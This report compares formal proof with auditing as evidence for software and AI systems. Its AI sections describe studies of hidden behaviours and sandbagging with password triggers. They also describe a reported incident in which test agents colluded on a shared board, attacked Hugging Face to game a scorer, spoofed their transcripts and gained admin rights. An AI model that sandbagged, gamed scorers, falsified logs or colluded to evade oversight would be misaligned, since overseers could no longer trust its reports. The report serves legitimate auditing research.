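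If the agents had failed independently, at least one of four would have succeeded about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Many agents together did no better than that, which suggests that they missed the same things, or that the right answer sometimes got lost when the researchers combined the findings.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditing on a wider range of faults. They trained 56 versions of an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The agent passed if any guess was right.

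Using ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its success depended heavily on what it was looking for. It found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. The best tool raised the overall rate to 58.0%. With this tool, a second AI model wrote many varied texts for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format, where the audited model's training not to confess might have less effect.

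Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse than this, so access to internals does not guarantee a better audit. One tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%. In some cases, a tool found useful evidence, but the agent could not tell it from noise or failed to draw the right conclusion.

The agent's success also depended on how a model had acquired its behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. Auditors of a real model don't know how a fault got there, so they cannot tell which success rate applies. The agent also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and much stronger models have since appeared.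 Auditors may do better now, but the models they have to audit are stronger too.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an auditor would find it 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the behaviour exists is still

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%.

The audit has more than halved the risk, which is useful but far from ruling the behaviour out.

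### Models that hide their abilities

The assumption of no false alarms is generous. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included honest models in their test and found that auditors often accused them of sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. Sandbagging could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, formed two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not underperform in this way, but the team could add harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to any of the models to mislead the auditors.

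The auditing team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and run probes on their internals. It correctly classified one of the five models, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. Declaring every model honest without testing would have got three right. In a second round of 80 person-hours, the auditors could also train the models, and they classified two correctly.

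Training was still the most useful method. Training on a single correct example from a test restored a sandbagging model's full performance on that test. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. That uncertainty matters less to a developer who only needs to know how capable the model is. For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend using such training to remove any sandbagging, since this proved easier than detecting it. They caution that a model that hides its abilities for reasons of its own may be harder to unlock than one that responds to a password.

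One team of auditors and ten models, including those from an easier practice game, are too few to give a reliable error rate. The opposing team also trained its models specifically to defeat the auditors. This is a reasonable imitation of a dishonest developer, but accidental faults may be easier to find.

### Levels of assurance

Because auditors can miss so much, people relying on an audit need to know how closely the auditors looked and what they accepted without checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems, and gives very rough cost estimates.

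| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1: limited** | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system from outside, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| **2: moderate** | Months; partial access to internals, logs, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
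| **3: high** | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Compromised monitoring systems, and collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| **4: very high** | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and hardware tests | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 audit might conclude that three weeks of external testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It would not establish whether more skilful prompting could have drawn out that ability. At level 2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers are using. The second check addresses a problem that arose with Balancer, where one of the auditors had read only an earlier version of the code.

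Level 4 is meant to provide "treaty-grade" confidence, which means that the audit's conclusion should hold even if a company with ample resources tries to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues envision using it, for example, to check whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety. One side might cheat by training an undeclared model on hidden computers, so auditors would account for computing power, take apart samples of hardware to check for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They would also use formally verified software to show where records came from, so the most demanding kind of audit would depend partly on proofs.

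Nobody can yet audit a company at level 4, and level 3 looks very difficult at best. Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if major investment began soon. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for leading companies. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could benefit from demand for audits, but their proposal is unusually specific about what each level would miss.

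They also want findings to expire, either after a set period or when something they depend on changes. A certificate would name the model version, safety settings and method of release it covers, and would lapse or drop to a lower status after a significant change. Auditors might examine slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would prompt a separate review, and automated monitoring would track the live system's behaviour continuously. Deciding which changes are significant is difficult because companies update AI systems often and there is no agreed threshold for repeating an audit.

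In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) describe and try out a prototype method for examining more ordinary AI systems. It covers both a system's results and how people designed, built and used it. The researchers call this "assurance" and reserve "audit" for a check on results, usually after release, but Brundage and colleagues would count both as auditing. The method consists of a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions, a scoring guide and a template for the final report.

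Kim and colleagues applied the prototype to a tool that labels documents at a large company and another that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the method works in different organisations and can identify problems particular to each system, though assessors need to be flexible and careful about timing. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because the team was testing its own method and had no complete list of either system's faults to check for ones the method had missed. The method also assumes that a good development process leads to good results, which the team did not try to establish.

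### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine the agents' records: two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which was working with METR. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

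OpenAI had given each agent the task of breaking into a practice target through a particular flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately. Many had impossible tasks, and on 8 July one agent began leaving messages asking for help in the storage area of a shared software library. About 1,200 agents eventually used this area to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

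The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's early account that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. The records also led METR to a different explanation. From the agents' messages and written reasoning, it concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

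METR had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. But many transcripts had gaps, so they covered only a little over 90% of what the agents did there.

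Some of the records were false. The agents wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts, and found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear signs of this tampering in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

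The message board was not completely secure either. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the computers that ran it. The software under investigation may therefore have been able to change the records itself, whereas at the Post Office it was Fujitsu's staff who could. METR thinks the agents probably did not alter the messages.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, too little time for anyone to read all the transcripts, so they relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the attackers. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and they made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. In one case, an agent under investigation had submitted malicious code with an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was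 deceptive. METR acknowledged that its method would not have protected it if the analysing agents had lied.

OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions. It could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect a whole level 1 audit to cost. METR admitted that some of its decisions about drafting and redaction were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but it stood by its conclusions.

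Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the investigation, criticised these restrictions. One refused to call the report independent "in any sense". Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps in their data. The later visits gave METR about 1,300 transcripts instead of 285, and it substantially revised its report. The extra access made the findings more reliable, but OpenAI could have refused it.

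The investigation established a good deal about the agents but much less about OpenAI, whose safeguards and response to the attack were outside METR's remit. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers why the safeguards failed, but METR did not check those claims. METR's investigation came too late to protect Hugging Face, since METR and OpenAI agreed on its terms on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack ended. METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers conduct, or at least review, investigations of the most serious ones.

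### Checking without the model's help

Some planted faults are provably impractical to find by testing. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a random 128-bit password, an auditor who tried a billion passwords a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding the right one. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Taylor and colleagues note. An agent's explanation of an action may not reflect what caused it, according to *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026).

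Auditors can ask for deeper access. The team looking for sandbagging did better once it could train the models, though it still misjudged most of them. Continuous monitoring in ordinary use may also reveal misbehaviour that a model avoids during tests. But AI agents produce so much text that other AI models will have to do most of the monitoring. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* worried that these monitors might describe misconduct too favourably, as the agents METR used for its analysis had. The reader also pointed out that a plan shared among many agents may not be obvious from any single transcript.

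Auditors can also look for what Dykstra calls "decoupled evidence", which does not depend on the model's own account. If an agent claims to have fixed a security flaw, the auditor can ignore its explanation and try the attack again. METR did something similar when it compared the message board with the transcripts.

Such a comparison is most convincing when the agents cannot alter either record. In July, the agents had learned to falsify parts of their transcripts and may have been able to edit the message board. Brundage and colleagues reserve tamper-evident logs across all of a company's systems for level 4, but the attack suggests that auditors already need such logs for agents under test.

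## Do standards and laws ask for proof or for audit?

In 1985, the US Department of Defense published criteria, known as the Orange Book, for rating computers that handle classified information. A product needed a protected log to earn even the third-lowest rating, but needed a formally verified design only for the highest. Most later standards similarly require records and tests for every product and proof for very few. AI laws have so far relied on audits, records and published plans.

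### Logs at C2, proof at A1

The Orange Book had four divisions, from D (minimal protection) up to A, subdivided into classes. Government evaluators examined products and rated them. From class C2 upwards, a system had to log events such as logins, file openings, deletions and operator actions. Each entry had to include the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded, and the system had to protect the log from unauthorised changes.

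A system in class A1, the highest, had the same security features as one in B3, the class below, but its developers had to supply more evidence. They wrote a formal model of the security policy (the rules about who may read or change what) and a formal specification of the top-level design. They then had to show that the design was consistent with the model, using formal techniques wherever tools existed. B3 already required some proof, because its policy model had to be proven sufficient to enforce the policy.

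Even A1, the Orange Book's top class, did not require a proof about the code. Developers could show informally that the code matched the specification, for example by mapping one to the other by hand, and a product could pass even if testing found a few correctable coding flaws. The Orange Book left proofs of source code to the future, so the seL4 team's 2009 proof went further than A1 had required. Proof did not replace the audit log either, because an A1 system still had to keep the C2 records and also alert an administrator when events suggested that a breach was imminent.

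Britain had a comparable rule for safety-critical military software, Defence Standard 00-55. Rushby (1989) wrote in *Formal Methods and Critical Systems In the Real World* that using formal methods in design was uncontroversial, but that people disagreed about using machine-checked proof for certification. His main concern was cost, because a thousand dollars spent on proof is a thousand dollars less for testing or backup equipment. He wanted developers to focus proof on components whose failure would bring down the whole system, and he could not imagine a serious approach to certification without extensive testing.

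A National Academies report described the Orange Book as "only an interim stage" because of its shortcomings. The Orange Book was withdrawn on 1 January 2000, according to the official listing, DoD Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985).

### Seven levels of scrutiny

In the Common Criteria, the international scheme that Rivest suggested for software-dependent voting machines, a document called the security target lists what a product is supposed to do. A separate evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, determines how closely evaluators examine whether it does so. The Orange Book combined the two kinds of requirement. The current assurance levels appear in Common Criteria (2022).

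At EAL1, evaluators can work without the developer's help. They test the product, read its manuals and search public sources for known weaknesses. From EAL2, the developer supplies design information and test results, and the evaluators repeat a sample of the tests. From EAL4, they also examine the implementation, which for software normally means source code. EAL4 is probably the highest level that a developer can afford to reach with an existing product.

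Common Criteria first requires formal mathematics at EAL6, where the developer must provide a formal model of selected security policies. EAL7 adds a formal specification of the product's functions and a formal high-level design. Evaluators must also confirm all the developer's test results instead of a sample. EAL7 gives better evidence about the design than EAL6, but evaluators consider the same strength of attacker at both levels. Common Criteria describes EAL7 as practical only for products with a narrow security function.

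Like A1, EAL7 does not by itself require a proof about the code, so a voting machine could reach the top level without anyone proving that its program counts correctly. The formal proof of correctness that Rivest calls for would have to be added as an extra requirement, which the scheme allows.

TechTarget's *Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL)* (2014) points out that a higher level doesn't make one product more secure than another, because their security targets may list different functions. An EAL7 certificate for a device that only lets data flow in one direction is no evidence of how well it stores passwords. A security target may also omit logging, so an EAL7 product could have a proven design and keep no audit trail, which the Orange Book would not have allowed.

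### Aircraft and railways

Aviation authorities in the US and Europe accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard, as a way to show that flight software is fit for use. It sorts software into five levels by how severe the effects of a failure would be, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Each authority's staff or delegates review plans, requirements, code and test records, and check that each requirement can be traced to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it. They approve the software only as part of an aircraft, engine or piece of equipment.

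At level A, the tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose software may deploy the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, only if A is true and at least one of B and C is true. A might mean that there is weight on the wheels, and B and C that two separate sensors detect the wheels spinning. There are eight combinations, but these four are enough:

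| A | B | C | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | deploy |
| false | true | false | do not deploy |
| true | false | false | do not deploy |
| true | false | true | deploy |

The first two rows differ only in A, the first and third only in B, and the last two only in C. With ten conditions, as few as 11 tests can be enough, instead of the 1,024 needed to test every combination.

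Testing only four of the eight combinations can miss mistakes. If a programmer wrote "exactly one of B and C" instead of "at least one", the program would pass all four tests but would not deploy the reversers when both sensors worked. DO-178C also requires tests of every requirement, which would probably catch such an obvious mistake but could miss subtler ones. A proof would cover all eight combinations.

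DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use proof in place of some reviews and tests. They have to justify that the method is sound and that its assumptions hold, so a tool like SobolBox, which relies on sampling, would not qualify. Developers still have to run tests on the actual hardware. In 1989, Rushby knew of no formally verified flight control system in service, so accepting proof as evidence was a considerable change.

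Industrial and railway standards go a little further. IEC 61508, for industrial safety systems, and EN 50128, the European railway software standard that EN 50716 replaced in 2023, grade software by safety integrity level, with 4 the most demanding. Both list techniques and rate them for each level. IEC 61508 "highly recommends" formal proof at level 4, and EN 50128 did so at levels 3 and 4. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the alternative to an independent assessor, so software can reach level 4 without a proof. The assessor examines the safety plan, the choice of techniques, the test records and the competence of the people who did the work.

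### Voting machines

In 2002, Congress created the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) and directed it to adopt voluntary guidelines for voting systems and provide for their testing and certification, according to the EAC's *Requirements for VVSG 2.0* (2021). A laboratory tests a machine against the guidelines, the EAC certifies it, and a state then decides whether to approve it. Almost all states still require certification, by law or in practice, according to CITP Blog's *New Voting Machine Purchases Should Be VVSG 2.0 Certified* (2026). Many states add only a cursory examination, mostly checking for federal certification and the ballot styles their laws require.

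The first version, VVSG 1.0, dates from 2005. EAC's *VVSG 1.0 vs. VVSG 2.0* (2025) describes its audit-trail and security requirements as a baseline, but according to CITP Blog, the machines bought under it and its successor, VVSG 1.1, were mostly easy to hack. A machine's approved audit trail could depend on the same software as its totals.

VVSG 2.0, adopted in 2021, requires software independence. The EAC's draft *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines* (2007) had already proposed this. Verified Voting especially welcomed the principle behind it, that a voting system "is auditable and enables evidence-based elections". A manufacturer can comply with paper records or end-to-end cryptography, and doesn't have to prove that the counting program is correct.

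Laboratories must therefore test the machine and also examine what officials and voters will be able to check after an election. They cannot examine whether anyone will do so, because the guidelines cover equipment, and audits fall under state law.

A CITP Blog writer who studied voting machines for two decades was at first sceptical that a standard could make manufacturers take security seriously. He now sees real evidence that it has, and cites a recent examination in Texas. This is only one case, and it concerns resistance to hacking more than the quality of audits.

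President Trump fired the commissioners of the EAC, the certifying body, in July 2026, but the agency has kept up much of its core work, according to Stella (2026) in *Despite Trump’s efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency*. Verified Voting had earlier urged the EAC to let technical staff revise the detailed requirements without a vote of the commissioners, which would make the guidelines less dependent on who holds those posts.

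### Why a certificate names a version

Evaluators examine specific code, hardware and settings, and a change to any of these can make their findings irrelevant, as happened with one audit of Balancer. Even EAL1 requires a unique label for the product. For an A1 rating, the Orange Book also required procedures to ensure that the copy a customer received exactly matched the master copy. Under DO-178C, developers submit an index that identifies the approved version of the software and the tools used to build it.

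*Conformity Assessment Process*, a chapter of the 2007 draft voting guidelines, lets a laboratory limit retesting after a small change if the manufacturer shows that the change does not affect matters such as security or how the machine interprets ballots. The laboratory must still check that the records list the right version of every component.

This slows repairs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA partly blames outdated certification rules for the difficulty election offices have in fixing known weaknesses. It wants officials to be able to install security updates immediately without affecting a machine's certification. But a certificate that stays valid after any update no longer describes the code that is running. Software independence eases this conflict, because officials can check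 the result against paper whichever version of the software counted the votes. A formally verified machine without paper would need its proof checked again after every update.

### What AI laws require

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the most detailed duties. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and their providers (the companies that place them on the market) must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Unlike the Orange Book, Article 12 does not explicitly require logs to be protected against tampering, although the Act's general cybersecurity rules may cover this. The omission is a weakness, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts.

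Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system and the provider's procedures meet the Act's requirements. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the provider does this itself. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, and products such as medical devices follow the assessment rules for that type of product. The assessment covers technical documentation, risk management, data, test results and the provider's quality controls. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. This exception suits systems that keep learning after release, but a completed assessment may then cover behaviour that nobody has observed yet.

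These duties were due to apply from August 2026. A later law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU's Digital Services Act relies more on outsiders than the AI Act does, because it requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits every year (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026). *SoK* presents both laws as creating demand for auditable evidence, and formal methods as one way to supply evidence "stronger than a checklist". A provider could submit a proof under the AI Act, but it doesn't have to.

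American states have focused on the companies that develop the most capable models. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, centres on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents rather than mandatory outside audits.

Two California bills have addressed who should audit AI. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol in a new state register. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. That defence would have rewarded developers for submitting to scrutiny, but also given them a reason to choose the most lenient certifier.

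At the federal level, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could dismiss an auditor whose findings it disliked without breaking the law.

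| Standard or law | What is examined | By whom | Evidence required | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Orange Book, C2** | Access controls and logging | Government evaluators | Tests, manuals and design documents | Absent |
| **Orange Book, A1** | The same, plus the full security design | Government evaluators | Formal policy model and specification, code analysis and tests | Required for the design |
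| **Common Criteria** | Functions named in the security target | Independent evaluators | Tests and documents, with source code from EAL4 | Required for policies at EAL6 and for the design at EAL7 |
| **DO-178C and DO-333** | Flight software and how it was developed | Aviation authority or its delegates | Traceable requirements, reviews and tests | Allowed in place of some tests |
| **IEC 61508 and EN 50128** | Safety software and how it was developed | Independent assessor | Safety plan, test records and justified techniques | Allowed, and highly recommended at the top levels |
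| **VVSG 2.0** | Voting equipment | Laboratory, then the EAC and the state | Tests, and a way to check results without trusting the software | Absent |
| **EU AI Act** | High-risk systems and their providers' procedures | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | Technical documents, tests and logs | Allowed but not mentioned |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Large frontier developers | Independent auditors | Annual audit | Absent |
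| **New York RAISE Act** | Large frontier developers | State officials and the public | Safety plans and incident reports | Absent |
| **White House accord** | Developers' internal controls | External auditor and board committee | None that a court can enforce | Absent |

### Why AI laws rely on audit

Lawmakers could hardly have required proofs about the models themselves, because nobody can yet specify "harmless" for a chatbot or verify a model of that size. If a law required a proof without stating what must be proved, developers could comply by proving something easy that protected nobody.

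Audits also cover conduct that no theorem about a model can address, such as ignoring a warning from staff. Auditors can start work now, while the science is unsettled, and lawmakers can raise the requirements later. A law that names a particular kind of proof might be out of date within a few years, as the Orange Book eventually was.

The strongest criticism is that such audits mostly certify procedure. An auditor may confirm that a developer followed its own safety plan, but the model may still be dangerous because the plan was inadequate. Testing the model directly would help, but tests can miss a lot, as the AuditBench results showed. Under the EU Act, many providers will assess themselves, and outsiders have little reason to trust those assessments.

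Kekatos and colleagues describe a similar problem in journalism. The professional code for fact-checkers has five commitments, four of which concern process, including a duty to describe sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check. This duty makes a verdict auditable but does not require the evidence to support it. Readers can follow the sources and judge the verdict themselves, whereas someone reading an AI developer's safety plan cannot test the model as the developer did.

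Aviation shows that rules about procedure can be useful. DO-178C largely covers how people develop software, because testing alone cannot establish the reliability that aircraft need. Regulators can compare these procedures with decades of flights and accident investigations, and change them when they fail, but frontier AI has no comparable record. The incident reports that New York requires could begin to build one if companies notice their incidents. OpenAI failed to do so during the attack on Hugging Face.

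The case for audit is also weaker for the ordinary software around a model, because engineers can specify who may change a log or which files an agent may open. The Orange Book required a proven design for such access controls in 1985. Kekatos and colleagues sorted 121 works on fact-checking and online information by what each one formalised. At the level of legal obligations, almost all the works were regulation or background material, and hardly any used formal methods. The survey covers only one field, but it suggests that regulators who wanted proof would first need help turning legal duties into specifications.

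## When is one enough, and how can the two be combined?

Standards often let developers choose between proof and other evidence, so whoever pays for a system has to decide how much of each to buy. The choice depends mainly on what happens after an error. Let p be the probability of a serious error, d the probability that somebody notices it in time to put it right, r the cost of doing so, and L the harm if nobody does. The expected cost is then

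p × (d × r + (1 − d) × L).

Proof lowers p, auditability raises d, and good records can also lower r. If nobody can correct an error in time, d is zero and the expected cost is p × L, so only a lower p helps. If auditors catch almost every error and corrections are cheap, the expected cost is close to p × r, and an expensive proof may not be worth it.

The formula leaves out two things. First, some requirements cannot be written down exactly, so nobody can prove that a system meets them. Second, p is an expert's estimate, which a losing candidate or an accused subpostmaster has little reason to accept. However small p is, they need evidence they can examine for themselves.

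### A pacemaker, a payment ledger and an AI agent

Suppose a doctor sets a pacemaker to keep a patient's heart at 60 beats a minute or more. After each beat, the device must either sense another within 1,000 milliseconds or deliver a pulse. Engineers can state this requirement exactly, and a failure could kill the patient before anybody read the device's log, so there is a strong case for proving that the device meets it. However, the requirement only covers beats that the device senses. Electrical interference can register as a heartbeat, in which case the pacemaker might withhold a pulse the patient needs and still meet its specification. Manufacturers therefore also need to audit records from devices in use, which can protect other patients even though it comes too late for the first one harmed.

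A payment ledger has even simpler rules. If a customer sends x pounds, the program must subtract x from one balance, add x to another and leave the others alone. Engineers can prove that the program does this, but not that the customer asked for the payment. Auditors can check the payment against the customer's receipt and the other bank's records, and the bank can reverse a wrong entry. An ordinary bank therefore needs audits, while proof is a useful addition for the arithmetic. Proof matters more on a blockchain because, as Balancer's users found, payments there are hard to reverse.

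Even a reversible error can usually be corrected only before a deadline. Ghale, Goré and Pattinson (2021), in *A Formally Verified Single Transferable Vote Scheme with Fractional Values*, describe a bug in vote-counting software in New South Wales that cut one candidate's chance of winning from 90% to 10%. She lost, and the bug became known only after the three-month period for a legal challenge had ended.

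When an AI agent has access to a company's systems, engineers can prove limits on its file access, its spending and its control over its own log, but only an audit can examine how well it behaves within those limits. The company can restore a document from an earlier version, but it cannot take back customer records that the agent has emailed to a stranger. It would therefore make sense to put proven limits on the irreversible actions and audit the rest, using logs that the agent cannot alter.

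### What AI has done to the cost of proof

Proof now takes much less time than it did when the seL4 team spent about 20 person-years on 8,700 lines of C. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel, in 102 days. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof about 1.6 million, or roughly 240 lines of proof for each line of code. Rocq checked the proof. The researchers also found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard mathematical model of the processor.

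The two projects proved different things about different kernels, so their costs are not directly comparable. The xv6 theorem implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or certain error messages. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy this, but anyone can run xv6 and see that it responds. The agents also had help from Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who laid out the overall plan, helped design the intermediate specifications and wrote prompts about three times as long as their paper.

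Fees for using AI models can still be high. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving seL4 again with one existing AI prover would cost roughly $0.9 million to $1.8 million, at $12.60 for each of 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals. The price per goal is an average from benchmark problems, which may be harder or easier than seL4's.

Without expert guidance, AI models do much worse. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,006 programming-contest problems. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.5% of them, but correct specifications for only 57.2% and proofs for 13.8%. It completed the whole task, from problem description to proven code, for 6.8%. Models do better when people have already done most of the work, as in the DafnyBench benchmark, where models restore missing hints to programs that come with a specification.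 The best single model solved about 89% of those problems, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

By November 2026, a system built on Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 7.8% on the LeetCode part of VeriContest, where GPT-5.5 had scored 5.5%. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), who built the system, warn in *Verified but Vacuous* that it and GPT-5.5 had different budgets and different chances to repair mistakes. Newer models may do better, but a person who wants proven code from a plain description should still expect to do much of the work.

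### The part that stays expensive

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) says that the leading models of late 2025 "crossed a threshold" in formal proof, and that reviewing specifications now matters more than ever. No tool equivalent to a proof checker will reject a specification that describes the wrong behavior.

Vempaty and colleagues measured how misleading a verifier's approval can be by reproducing an earlier method for generating Dafny programs and running it on a set of simple coding problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but about 95% of those had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as whether the program would finish, but not whether its answer was right. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification. The other postconditions may still have had some value, and the earlier method had never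 asked the model for any, so the fault lies in reporting the 99.1% as if it measured correctness.

Their own system requires such a reference, but on two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. The causes may include the translation from Dafny into Rust, faulty tests, and specifications too weak to rule out a wrong answer.

Experts make this kind of mistake too. Xie and colleagues had people review every specification in their benchmark, then tested whether the postconditions would reject wrong answers. Sixty were incomplete. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if it is absent. The specification did not rule out other negative positions, so it accepted −9 and −8.

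Drafting a specification has become cheap. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports an average of about $0.62 in model fees. Specifying and verifying one real parser by hand took people five months, although that was a different job. An AI model that infers a specification from existing code may also write the code's bugs into it. The hard part is finding out what people need and checking that the specification matches those needs.

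### Checking an answer instead of a program

A certificate avoids much of the work of proving a program correct, because the program only has to supply evidence for each answer it gives. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, and also outputs the numbers −3 and 7. We can check that 21 divides both numbers, since 1071 = 51 × 21 and 462 = 22 × 21. We can also check that

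−3 × 1071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger. The answer is therefore right even if the program has bugs and the chip is faulty. Someone has to prove once that a valid certificate guarantees a correct answer. After that, anyone can check each answer with a little arithmetic.

Certificates are more valuable when the search for an answer is too complicated to trust. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps two items if they are out of order. For decades, the smallest known network for 11 items had 35 comparisons. Checking that this network works is easy, because a network that sorts every list of 11 zeros and ones sorts any 11 items, and there are only 2¹¹ = 2,048 such lists. Showing that 34 comparisons are never enough is much harder. Each comparison can involve any of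 55 pairs, so there are 55³⁴, or about 10⁵⁹, possible networks with 34 comparisons.

*An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (Harder, 2020) settled the question for 11 items with a program that used new mathematical results to skip most of the search. The program produced a certificate deriving the lower limit, and a second program, proven correct in Isabelle/HOL, checked it. A bug in the search could have wasted Harder's time, but it could not have made the checker accept a false result unless the checker's trusted base had also failed. The answer for 12 items followed from an older theorem, which states that a network for n items needs at least log₂ n more comparisons, rounded up, than one for n − 1. For n = 12 that is four more, making at least 39, and a network with 39 was already known.

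### Certificates for elections

*Vote Counting as Mathematical Proof* (2015) applies the same idea to elections. It treats a count as a series of steps that must each follow one of the official rules, so a full record of the steps is a certificate for the result.

*Verified Certificate Checking for Counting Votes* (Ghale, Pattinson and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example for the single transferable vote, which fills several seats from ranked ballots. The example has two seats, three candidates and five ballots, and a candidate needs 8/3 votes to win a seat. If a winner has more than that, the surplus passes to the voters' next choices.

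| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Count first choices** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Elect A and pass on the surplus** | elected | 10/9 | 11/9 |
| **Eliminate B** | elected | out | 11/9 |
| **Give C the last seat** | elected | out | elected |

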